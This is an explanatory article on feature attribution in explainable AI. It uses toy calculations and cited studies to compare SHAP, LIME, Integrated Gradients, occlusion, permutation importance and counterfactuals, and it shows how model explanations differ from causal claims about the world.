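# Using explainable AI to find which features of an environment drive decisions and outcomes

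## What it means for a feature to matter

Explainable artificial intelligence tries to show why a computer model gave a particular output. Many of its methods use feature attribution, which gives each input a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to a prediction. A bank can use these scores to see why its model marked an applicant as a poor risk. Analysts also use them to learn about the situation being modeled, such as why customers leave, which genes affect a patient's response to a drug, or what a game-playing program responds to on the screen. For this second use, the scores must do more than explain a prediction, and how much more depends on what people mean when they say that a feature matters.

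### A firm that wants to keep its subscribers

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate a firm that trains a model to predict which customers will renew a subscription. The article is part of the documentation for SHAP, the attribution tool most common in business research. They wrote the rules that determine whether each of 10,000 customers renews, so they know what causes renewal. The model sees eight features of each customer. When they scored these features, the discount offered, the advertising money spent on the customer and the number of bugs the customer had reported scored highest.

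A manager would want to act on that list, but the directions of the scores are a reason to hesitate. More bug reports raised the predicted chance of renewal, and larger discounts lowered it. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, running into one slightly reduces it, discounts slightly increase it, and advertising has no effect. So discounts are the only one of the top three features that affects renewal, and their score is in the wrong direction.

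The model still forecasts well. Customers who need the product use it heavily, find more bugs, bother to report them, and renew. Sales staff give the biggest discounts to the customers they expect to lose. A finance department can use both patterns to estimate next year's revenue as long as everyone keeps behaving as before. Problems start when another department treats the same scores as a list of things to change.

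Three questions hide in the phrase "what matters for renewal":

- The model question: which features move the model's prediction? Here the answer includes discounts, advertising and bug reports.
- The agent question: which features move an agent's behaviour or results? An agent is any person or program that observes a situation and acts in it. The sales staff are agents, and they respond to how much a customer seems to need the product, which is not among the model's eight inputs.
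- The world question: which features move the outcome itself? In the simulation these include the customer's need for the product, how recently the firm upgraded it, and the regional economy.

The agent question has two parts, because a feature can change what an agent does without changing the outcome. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that follows road signs showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and the vehicle turns right. Both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the sign determines the turn but doesn't affect the distance travelled. The vehicle ignores the distance printed on the sign, but an onlooker could use it to predict how long the trip will be.

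Published work often treats an answer to the model question as an answer to the world question. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or a similar tool, LIME, mostly in business research, and found that 42.5% treated the scores as evidence about the underlying data. For example, *Explainability, risk modeling, and segmentation based customer churn analytics for personalized retention* (2025) infers from a high score for complaints that better complaint handling should bring immediate results. By contrast, *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026), a study for mobile operators, presents its findings as predictors and leaves it to a separate analysis of treatment effects to establish whether any campaign would reduce departures.

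Companies often try to retain customers by moving them to plans that better fit their usage, on the theory that people who overpay will leave. *The perils of proactive churn prevention using plan recommendations*, by Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, tested this strategy in a randomized trial. The trial covered 65,000 South American mobile customers, according to Columbia Business School's *Some customers are best left alone*. Over the next three months, 10% of the customers encouraged to switch plans cancelled, compared with 6% of those left alone. The researchers attribute the difference to the campaign breaking customers' habit of staying put and drawing their attention to what they had been spending. This strategy was not based on attribution scores, but strategies that are need the same kind of test.

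### Observing and intervening

A feature is a measurable aspect of a situation that a model or agent receives as input, such as a customer's income, a price or a patch of pixels. A model is a rule, usually fitted to past records, that turns features into a prediction. The data-generating process is the mechanism, real or simulated, that produces the outcomes in those records. This process operates in an environment, which is the whole setting of the decision and usually includes things that neither the model nor the agent observes, such as a customer's need for the product.

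Observational records show which customers had a discount and which renewed. An intervention sets the feature from outside, for instance by giving everyone the discount. The two can differ even in the direction of the effect they show. In an invented example of 200 customers, half are keen on the product and half are lukewarm, and the sales team aims its discounts at the lukewarm half.

| Customers who renewed | With discount | Without discount |
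|---|---|---|
| Keen | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Lukewarm | 36 of 80 (45%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All | 55 of 100 (55%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

In the records, 55% of customers with a discount renew, compared with 80% of those without one. Yet within each keenness group, the discount raises the renewal rate by five percentage points. The firm could expect 70% of all 200 customers to renew if it gave everyone the discount, and 65% if it gave it to nobody. Keenness is a confounder, a factor that influences both the feature and the outcome and so makes them move together. A model that does not receive keenness as an input will learn to associate discounts with customers leaving, and a correct explanation of that model will show the same association.

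Statisticians write P(Y | X = x) for the chance of outcome Y among cases where the feature happens to equal x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) for the chance of Y after someone sets the feature to x. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation to write the world question as a formula. For each feature, the formula is E[Y | do(X = +1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)], the average outcome after setting the feature one standard deviation above its mean minus the average after setting it one below. A feature is decision-relevant if some deliberate change to it would alter the decision or outcome at issue.

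Random assignment makes the two quantities agree. If a coin flip decides who gets the discount, keen and lukewarm customers are equally likely to receive it, so the confounder no longer biases the comparison. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) prove that, under randomisation and two standard conditions, a feature has no association with the outcome exactly when it has no effect on it. Without randomisation, analysts can try to measure the confounders and adjust for them, as in the table above, but they cannot adjust for confounders that nobody measured. *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail* (2025) reports that, on real sales data, the estimated effect had the correct sign once the analysis included several confounders.

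### Overlapping features and interchangeable models

Even with no hidden confounder, features carry overlapping information. A widely used practice dataset describes 7,043 customers of a fictional telephone company. One of its columns, total charges, is almost exactly the number of months a customer has stayed multiplied by the monthly bill. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* (Gaddamwar, 2026) fitted a logistic regression, a simple additive model, to this data and found total charges second in importance only to length of stay. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (Roy, 2026) used tree-based models on the same data and found that total charges ranked ninth and that removing the column lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

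When two features are this closely correlated, a model can combine them in many ways to make nearly the same predictions, and each feature's score depends on the combination the model learned. For one high-risk customer in Gaddamwar's study, a short time with the company pushed the prediction towards leaving, while low total charges pushed it back towards staying, even though total charges largely reflect how long a customer has stayed.

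Raskutti and colleagues separate five senses in which a feature can be relevant, and the total charges column illustrates the differences. The column is associated with leaving because it rises with length of stay. It adds almost no information once the other columns are known, so it does little for accuracy, but a fitted model may still rely heavily on it. The fifth sense is whether the column has any causal effect, which the other four cannot establish.

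Low scores can also mislead. In Dillon and colleagues' simulation, sales calls raise renewal partly by leading to further contact with the customer, and the contact gets much of the credit in the model. The contact is a mediator, a feature that carries another feature's effect to the outcome. Flaxman and colleagues construct the extreme case, in which the whole effect of one feature passes through a second. Changing the first would change the outcome a great deal, but its importance score is low because the second already provides all the information the model needs. A feature can also get substantial credit for a prediction when it is unrelated to the outcome. Such a feature, called a suppressor, improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. For example, a microphone pointed away from a speaker helps an engineer recover the speaker's words by subtracting the hum of the room,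 even though its signal is unrelated to those words.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but fails when the link between the two is broken. In the telephone data, 45.3% of customers who pay by electronic cheque leave, compared with 15.2% of those who pay automatically by credit card. Gaddamwar interprets this to mean that the cheque payers are less attached to the company. If so, moving everyone to card payments would not make these customers more attached, but the model would then rate them as unlikely to leave.

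Good accuracy does not show which features a model should use. Gaddamwar compared four types of model on AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks customers who leave above those who stay, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All four scored between 0.831 and 0.841. A set of models that predict about equally well on the same data, possibly by using different features, is called a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Wang and colleagues trace the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman in 2001 and point out that an explanation of any one model in the set is only one of many that fit the data. When an analyst reports the top features of the highest-scoring model, that model's lead is often so small that another sample of customers would reverse it.

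### Faithful to the model, wrong about the world

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what drives the model, whether or not the model is right about the world. Some authors call it correctness. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two standards for checking an explanation: the features responsible for the outcome in the data-generating process, and the features that influence the model's prediction. Faithfulness concerns the second, so an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model that relies on spurious correlations.

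A toy model might predict a 60% chance of renewal for a customer with two bug reports, the average number, and add three percentage points for each further report. It would then predict 69% for a customer with five reports, and a faithful explanation would attribute nine points to the reports. That explanation describes exactly how the model reached 69%, but it is wrong about the customer if reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, as in Dillon and colleagues' simulation. A better attribution method would return the same nine points, because the error is in the model.

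Flaxman and colleagues produced the same situation with real data. They took a marketing experiment in which a retailer had e-mailed randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website, and they added a column containing the outcome plus noise. The model they trained on the enlarged table reached an AUC of 0.998, and SHAP ranked the added column first. This ranking was faithful to the model, which did depend on the column, but changing the column would not bring anyone to the website. Their own method, which tries to estimate causal effects from observational tables, also gave the column a large effect.

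The right standard depends on who is asking. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a rejected loan applicant with a cancer biologist. The applicant wants to know what to change to get the loan. Because the bank's model makes that decision, an answer to the model question is useful as it stands, at least while the bank keeps the model. The biologist wants to know which genes determine the response to a drug and has no interest in the particular model, since many others would fit. An answer to the model question can still suggest genes to test in the laboratory.

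### What the methods were built to do

MYCIN, an experimental system from the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. Models fitted to data often have no such rules, so researchers needed another way to explain their output. Two attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, appeared in 2016 and 2017. SHAP adapts a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players.

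*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes the task as distributing a model's prediction score for a specific input among that input's features. This description does not include the actual outcome, such as whether the customer renewed or the borrower repaid. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists claims from published applied papers that go beyond it, such as the claim that one feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". Another listed claim is wrong even about the model, because a score of 0.2 for income does not mean that one more unit of income would raise the prediction by 0.2. According to the paper, no standard attribution method supports such claims without strong additional assumptions about the data-generating process.

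### Which evidence can answer which question

Researchers have tested attribution in several ways, and a good result on one question does not carry over to the others.

| Kind of evidence | What it relies on | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | The mathematics of the scores | Model |
| Causal analysis | Stated assumptions about what causes what | World, if the assumptions hold |
| Simulated data | A data-generating process that the researchers wrote | World, within the simulation; also model |
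| Trained networks | Features that researchers inserted or removed | Model |
| Game-playing agents | Play before and after a change to the game | Agent |
| Language-model agents | Choices under randomised changes to the setting | Agent |
| Studies of readers | What people conclude or decide after seeing an explanation | None directly; they show how people use the answers |
| Cases from medicine, science and lending | Follow-up experiments, or checks on a working model | World where an experiment followed; otherwise model |

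## How feature importance is calculated

Most attribution methods compare a model's prediction with what it would have predicted without a feature. A model that takes income as an input can't run without an income value, so each method needs a substitute for the missing value. The scores depend on that substitute and on how the method divides credit between features that jointly affect the prediction.

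A toy model shows both effects. A lender scores applicants by income, a, and savings, b, each on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (ample):

f(a, b) = 2a + b + 4ab

One applicant has ample income and ample savings, and so scores 7. The scores for the four extreme cases are:

| | No savings | Ample savings |
|---|---|---|
| No income | 0 | 1 |
| Ample income | 2 | 7 |

Income alone adds 2 points and savings alone add 1. The other 4 points appear only when an applicant has both, which statisticians call an interaction. The formula doesn't assign those 4 points to either feature, and the methods below differ mainly in how they handle them. The baseline, the reference input that a method compares the prediction against, is an applicant with neither income nor savings.

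### Permutation importance

Permutation importance gives each feature a single score for a whole dataset. The analyst shuffles one column, so that each applicant gets a randomly chosen applicant's value, and measures how much the model's error grows. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write the score for feature j as

E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

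Here L is the loss (a penalty for wrong predictions), X̃ⱼ is the shuffled column, and X₋ⱼ is all the other columns. The analyst has to choose the loss and the dataset.

Suppose the four kinds of applicant in the table are equally common and the model predicts their outcomes perfectly. Shuffling income gives half of them the wrong income. Their predictions are off by 2 if they have no savings and by 6 if they do, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to ½ × (4 + 36)/2 = 10. Shuffling savings instead produces errors of 1 and 5, and the mean squared error rises to 6.5. These scores are in squared points, so they are not shares of the applicant's 7.

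Shuffling a column breaks its link with the outcome, but also its links with the other columns. If every applicant had either both income and savings or neither, shuffling would create applicants unlike any in the data. The scores would still be 10 and 6.5. A conditional version of the method shuffles income only among people with the same savings. It would give both features a score of 0, because people with the same savings would all have the same income.

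A related method called LOCO (leave one covariate out) deletes the column and retrains the model. It would also give both features 0, because a retrained model could predict just as well from the remaining column. Ewald and colleagues ran permutation importance and LOCO on 731 days of bicycle rental records, using a model with good accuracy. Both methods put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the records began among the six most important features, but in different orders.

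### Occlusion

Occlusion explains a single case. It replaces one feature with a neutral value, leaves the others alone, and records the change:

score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced)

Removing income lowers the applicant's score from 7 to 1, so income gets an importance of 6. Removing savings lowers the score from 7 to 2, so savings get 5. The two importances add up to 11, which is more than the whole prediction, because removing either feature also removes the 4 points from their interaction, and the method counts those points twice.

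Occlusion can also underestimate a feature's importance. If a lender approved anyone who had either income or savings, removing just one from an applicant with both would not change the decision, so each would score 0.

The analyst chooses the neutral value and how much of the input to hide at once. Analysts usually slide a patch across an image or hide one word of a text at a time. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) replaced each word or word fragment with a blank marker and recorded how far the model's probability for a diagnostic category fell.

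### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the prediction changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the toy model, the gradients are

∂f/∂a = 2 + 4b and ∂f/∂b = 1 + 4a

The gradient-based scores for this applicant are 6 and 5. They match the occlusion scores because the toy model's output changes linearly with each feature when the other is fixed, which is rarely true of real models. Gradients need no baseline because the method doesn't remove any features, and a single backward pass through a neural network computes them for all inputs. They do not work for models made of decision trees, because those models' predictions change in jumps.

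The size of a gradient depends on the feature's units. If the lender recorded income on a scale from 0 to 100, the gradient for income would drop from 6 to 0.06, and savings would appear far more important. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value, a method called input × gradient, gives income a score of 6 on either scale.

Gradients can also miss a feature's importance where the output is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets an importance of zero, even though raising x from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1.

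### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to avoid this problem. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and averages the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example with the flat stretch, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average gradient of ½ by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the full change in output.

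For the loan applicant, income and savings rise together. The gradient for income climbs steadily from 2 to 6 and averages 4, while the gradient for savings climbs from 1 to 5 and averages 3. The scores, 4 and 3, add up to 7, which equals the prediction minus the baseline prediction. This property is called completeness, and Integrated Gradients has it for almost any model with gradients.

In practice, a program takes the gradient at a limited number of points, which Sundararajan and colleagues estimate at between 20 and 300. With 20 points, each at the end of its step, the toy model's scores are 4.1 and 3.1. With a single step and a zero baseline, the method reduces to input × gradient, and the scores are 6 and 5. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that researchers who study the inner workings of language models have rediscovered this one-step version and call it "attribution patching".

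The analyst must choose a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for pictures, but the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is then zero for every black pixel, so a cat's black fur always gets a score of zero. If the lender's baseline were an applicant with ample income and no savings, the scores would be (0, 5). Those scores account for the difference between this applicant's 7 points and the baseline applicant's 2.

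The path is also a choice. Raising income first and savings second gives (2, 5), and the reverse order gives (6, 1). Sundararajan and colleagues favoured the straight line because it always treats interchangeable features alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to their claims that the method is unique. However, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of conditions, each of which only this method satisfies.

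### Shapley values

The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could arrive.

| Order of arrival | Points added by income | Points added by savings |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then savings | 2 | 5 |
| Savings, then income | 6 | 1 |
| Average | 4 | 3 |

Shapley devised this average for the players in a game. Beechey and colleagues illustrate it with a parliament of 100 members in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties can pass a vote together, but no party can pass one alone. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always gives it enough votes. Each party is second in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of ⅓, including the party with 2 seats.

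When the players are features, the analyst needs a value function, v(S), which gives the model's prediction when only the features in the set S are known. For n features that together form the set N, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The last bracket is what feature i adds to the set S. The fraction in front of it is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

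Shapley proved that this is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), which is completeness under another name.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Nullity: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

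The axioms are enough to score the loan applicant without listing any orders. Linearity lets us treat 2a, b and 4ab as separate models. Nullity and efficiency assign the 2 points from 2a to income and the 1 point from b to savings. Symmetry and efficiency split the 4 points from 4ab evenly. Income again gets 4 points in total and savings gets 3. Always splitting the whole prediction evenly, which here gives each feature 3.5 points, would satisfy every axiom except nullity, because it also gives points to features the model doesn't use.

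Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree here, but not always. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(a, b), the smaller of the two values, with a = 1, b = 3 and a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to a, because a is the smaller value all along the straight path from the baseline. The Shapley values are ½ each, because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed from zero to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

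### LIME

LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. It creates many altered copies of the case, runs the original model on each, gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the case, and fits a linear model to the results. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

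where z is an altered copy, π(z) is its weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The analyst chooses how to alter the case, how quickly the weights fall with distance, and how strong the penalty is.

For the loan applicant there are four combinations of features switched on and off. Suppose that the original has weight 1 and that each feature switched off multiplies the weight by w. With no complexity penalty, the scores work out as

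income: 2 + 4/(1 + w), savings: 1 + 4/(1 + w)

If all four combinations count equally (w = 1), the scores are (4, 3). If each switched-off feature cuts a combination's weight to a third (w = ⅓), they are (5, 4). As w approaches zero, they approach (6, 5), the scores from occlusion and gradients. Only the width of the neighbourhood changes, while the model, applicant and baseline stay the same. LIME's scores need not be complete either. At w = ⅓, the fitted line predicts 6.75 for this applicant rather than the actual 7.

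How LIME switches a feature off depends on the type of data. In text, it deletes a word. In an image, it replaces a patch of similar pixels with the average of the pixels around it. In a table, it draws new values for the columns. Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that the standard software also sorts each numerical column into four bands unless the user turns this off. Without the bands, a LIME score is a slope, the change in prediction per standard deviation of the feature.

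### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and several other methods all produce an explanation of the same form:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Each zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions for such an explanation. The scores and the starting value φ₀ must add up to the prediction (local accuracy), and absent features must score zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every set, that feature's score must not fall (consistency). LIME's usual weights break local accuracy or consistency.

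The proof assumes a value function is given, so the analyst still has to choose one. Lundberg and Lee define the value of a set as the expected prediction given the known features. In practice, the software often fills in the unknown features from a sample of other cases, called the background data. This method gives a different value when features are correlated. If the background data contains the four kinds of applicant in equal numbers, the average score is 2.5, and the applicant's SHAP values are 2.5 for income and 2 for savings. These add up to 4.5, the difference between the applicant's score and the average.

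Exact calculation requires the value of every subset of features. Twelve features have 4,096 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion. One way round this is to sample orders of arrival at random and average what each feature adds. Lundberg and Lee's alternative, KernelSHAP, turns the sum into a regression like LIME's:

1. Pick a sample of subsets of the n features.
2. For each subset, keep those features at their actual values, fill in the others from the background data, and average the model's predictions.
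3. Fit a linear model to these averages, giving a subset of size s the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size.
4. Read off the coefficients as the scores.

The weights are largest for very small and very large subsets. With 12 features, a subset of one or eleven has about 250 times the weight of a subset of six. The empty and full subsets have infinite weight, so the fitted line must match the model exactly at both. With the zero baseline, the toy model's line must therefore equal 0 for the empty subset and 7 for the full one, while fitting the outputs of 2 for income alone and 1 for savings alone as closely as possible. The closest fit overshoots both by 2, which gives 4 for income and 3 for savings.

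KernelSHAP gives the exact Shapley values if it includes all subsets of features, but only an estimate that varies from run to run if it uses a sample of them. Patel used 1,500 subsets and 40 background cases for a model with 12 features, and each explanation took about 2.5 seconds.

SHAP values can be calculated with shortcuts for some kinds of model. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. This calculation gave the nine points for bug reports in the renewal example. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP calculates exact values in time proportional to the number of trees times the number of leaves times the square of the depth, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. For neural networks, Deep SHAP combines approximate values for the network's parts into values for the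 whole network.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would reverse the decision. The usual aim is to find the smallest such change:

minimise the distance between x and x*, subject to decision(x*) ≠ decision(x)

Suppose the lender approves scores of 1.5 or more. Removing the applicant's income leaves a score of 1 and reverses the approval. Removing the savings leaves a score of 2, so the approval stands. Income is therefore decisive by itself and savings are not, although every method above assigns savings substantial importance.

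This result depends on the threshold, which does not affect the attribution scores. Removing either feature alone would reverse the approval if the lender required 2.5 points, but not if it required 0.5.

Counterfactuals are most useful to people who have been turned down. An applicant with ample savings and no income scores 1 but would reach 1.5 with an income of only 1/12 on the lender's scale. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) calls the search for such minimal changes algorithmic recourse.

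The analyst has to choose how to measure distance and which features may change. If distance is the sum of the changes in the two features, the smallest change that reverses the approved applicant's decision is to lower income alone, to just under 1/12. If distance is measured in a straight line, the smallest change is to lower both, income to about 0.16 and savings to about 0.72. Programs that search for counterfactuals also balance competing criteria differently. *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (2026) compared a new program with two established ones, DiCE and ReLAX, on criteria that included whether the suggested change altered the prediction and how few features it changed. None of the three was best on every dataset.

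### Seven methods, different questions

Each method gives a correct answer to its own question about the toy model.

| Method | What it measures | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Growth in squared error over all applicants after shuffling the feature | 10 | 6.5 |
| Occlusion | Fall in this applicant's score when the feature alone goes to zero | 6 | 5 |
| Gradient | Rate at which the score rises with the feature at this point | 6 | 5 |
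| Integrated Gradients | Share of the score built up as all features rise together from the baseline | 4 | 3 |
| Shapley value | Average gain from adding the feature, over all orders | 4 | 3 |
| LIME | Slope of the best linear fit around the applicant | 4 to 6 | 3 to 5 |
| Counterfactual, threshold 1.5 | Whether removing the feature alone reverses the approval | Yes | No |

A lender who wants to know what would happen if the applicant spent all their savings needs the occlusion value of 5, not the Shapley value of 3. Savings are worth 5 points with ample income and 1 point with no income, so the Shapley value doesn't match the effect of removing them in either case. It is a fair share of the total, which is useful when someone has to account for all 7 points.

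*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if both use the same value function, baseline, path and way of altering inputs. Otherwise the disagreement reflects differences in those choices.

### How often the methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters with real models. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Nearly all said the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

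The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods: plain gradients, input × gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input. In one test, a neural network used seven features to classify criminal defendants as high or low risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Sampling error can explain little of this, because the researchers ran the sampling methods until the scores settled, and seven features have only 128 subsets, so they could calculate the Shapley values exactly.

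Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and input × gradient agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This fits the idea that the methods measure different things. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure a slope per unit of the feature, while input × gradient and Integrated Gradients multiply a slope by the feature's distance from a baseline. The two pairs can therefore rank features differently even when the slopes are the same.

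The methods disagreed more on a model that sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words held the same position in both lists. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that feature size may explain this gap, since LIME and KernelSHAP scored large patches and the gradient methods scored single pixels. But the two pairs also used different methods, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of feature size from the effect of method.

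Newer studies also find partial agreement between methods. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues applied five methods to a language model that classifies medical abstracts, and compared the 20 words that each method ranked highest. The average Jaccard index (shared words divided by all distinct words in the two lists) was 0.27, which is equivalent to two lists sharing eight or nine of their 20 words. All five methods picked "metastatic" in an abstract about cancer, but no word appeared in all five lists for an abstract from the vague category of general conditions. The researchers infer that explanations agree more when the model is more reliable, but they compared the methods on only one abstract per category, which is too few to support a general rule.

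In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression and brain recordings, gradient methods and methods that alter the input produced partly similar rankings, while a version of Deep SHAP agreed least with the rest. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) found much stronger agreement between the rankings that DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP produced over a whole dataset of sleep recordings. Both methods compare the input with a baseline. Some channels that were important overall, such as the pulse, still had fairly low agreement in individual explanations.

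LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on random samples, so each can also give different scores when run again on the same case. Patel repeated the explanations for 120 people in a census dataset and found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP. Part of the gap may come from the settings, since KernelSHAP used 60,000 altered inputs per explanation and LIME used 5,000.

Patel also grouped people's ages into bands before passing them to the same model. KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than its usual variation between runs under all six banding schemes, while LIME's did so under only two. The ranking of the features barely changed with either method, so in this dataset it was safer to report than the scores.

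In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues asked 14 people who had encountered disagreements between explanations at work how they resolved them. Seven relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way to decide. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

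## Proofs about what importance scores can say of a model

Several proofs establish limits on what attributions can reveal about a model, however accurately they are calculated. These limits concern only the model question, so they would apply even if the model were right about the world.

### One score, opposite slopes

Suppose a lender's model uses a single feature, income, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the baseline is an applicant with no income. Because income is the only feature, completeness gives it the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and every other complete method must therefore return the same score. Here are four models that all give 3 points to an applicant with an income of 0.6.

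| Model | No income | Income of 0.6 | Income of 0.7 | Attribution for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 0 |

Model B's score rises to 4 points at an income of 0.4 and then falls. An applicant who wants more points would need to raise their income under model A and lower it under model B, and has no reason to change it under model C, but the attribution is 3 in all three cases. A small raise changes the score by the same amount under model D as under model A, but model D's attribution is 0.

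In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this can happen with any number of features and any method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have this property.

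People draw conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2021), who studied which eligibility rules cancer trials could drop and took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival results. The proof assumes features that vary continuously, so it does not strictly cover rules that are either on or off, but the inference is still unsafe because a rule's effects can cancel out. If adding a rule raises the result by one point when a second rule is absent and lowers it by one point when the second rule is present, the first rule's Shapley value in that pair is zero.

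### The theorem as a test

The proof treats the analyst as someone running a statistical test. The analyst sees the scores for one case and must choose between two claims about the model's behaviour near that case, such as "a bit more income raises the prediction" and "a bit more income lowers it". The test h turns the scores into a probability of choosing "lowers". Its quality depends on how it does in the worst case:

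- Specificity is the lowest probability of choosing "raises" across all the models for which "raises" is true.
- Sensitivity is the lowest probability of choosing "lowers" across all the models for which "lowers" is true.

An analyst who ignores the scores and says "lowers" 30% of the time at random has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Random guessing always gives two numbers that add up to 1. The theorem states that no test based on the scores of a complete and linear method can do better:

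specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The proof builds a pair of models that no such test can tell apart.

1. Choose a rising curve and a falling curve for income near the applicant's actual income. Build one model that follows the rising curve there and one that follows the falling curve. Both ignore every other feature.
2. Outside that neighbourhood, continue each curve with straight lines. Choose their slopes so that the model's average prediction over the baseline equals its prediction for the applicant. By completeness, income then scores 0 in both models.
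3. The ignored features also score 0, so the two models have identical scores.
4. The test must therefore choose "lowers" with the same probability, p, for both models. Its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p, and these add up to 1.

The same construction works for any other target score and any other pair of behaviours, such as "responds to income" and "ignores income".

Step 2 needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must include some incomes outside the neighbourhood (one training example is enough), because otherwise the straight lines would not affect the average. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to follow the chosen curve near the applicant and straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

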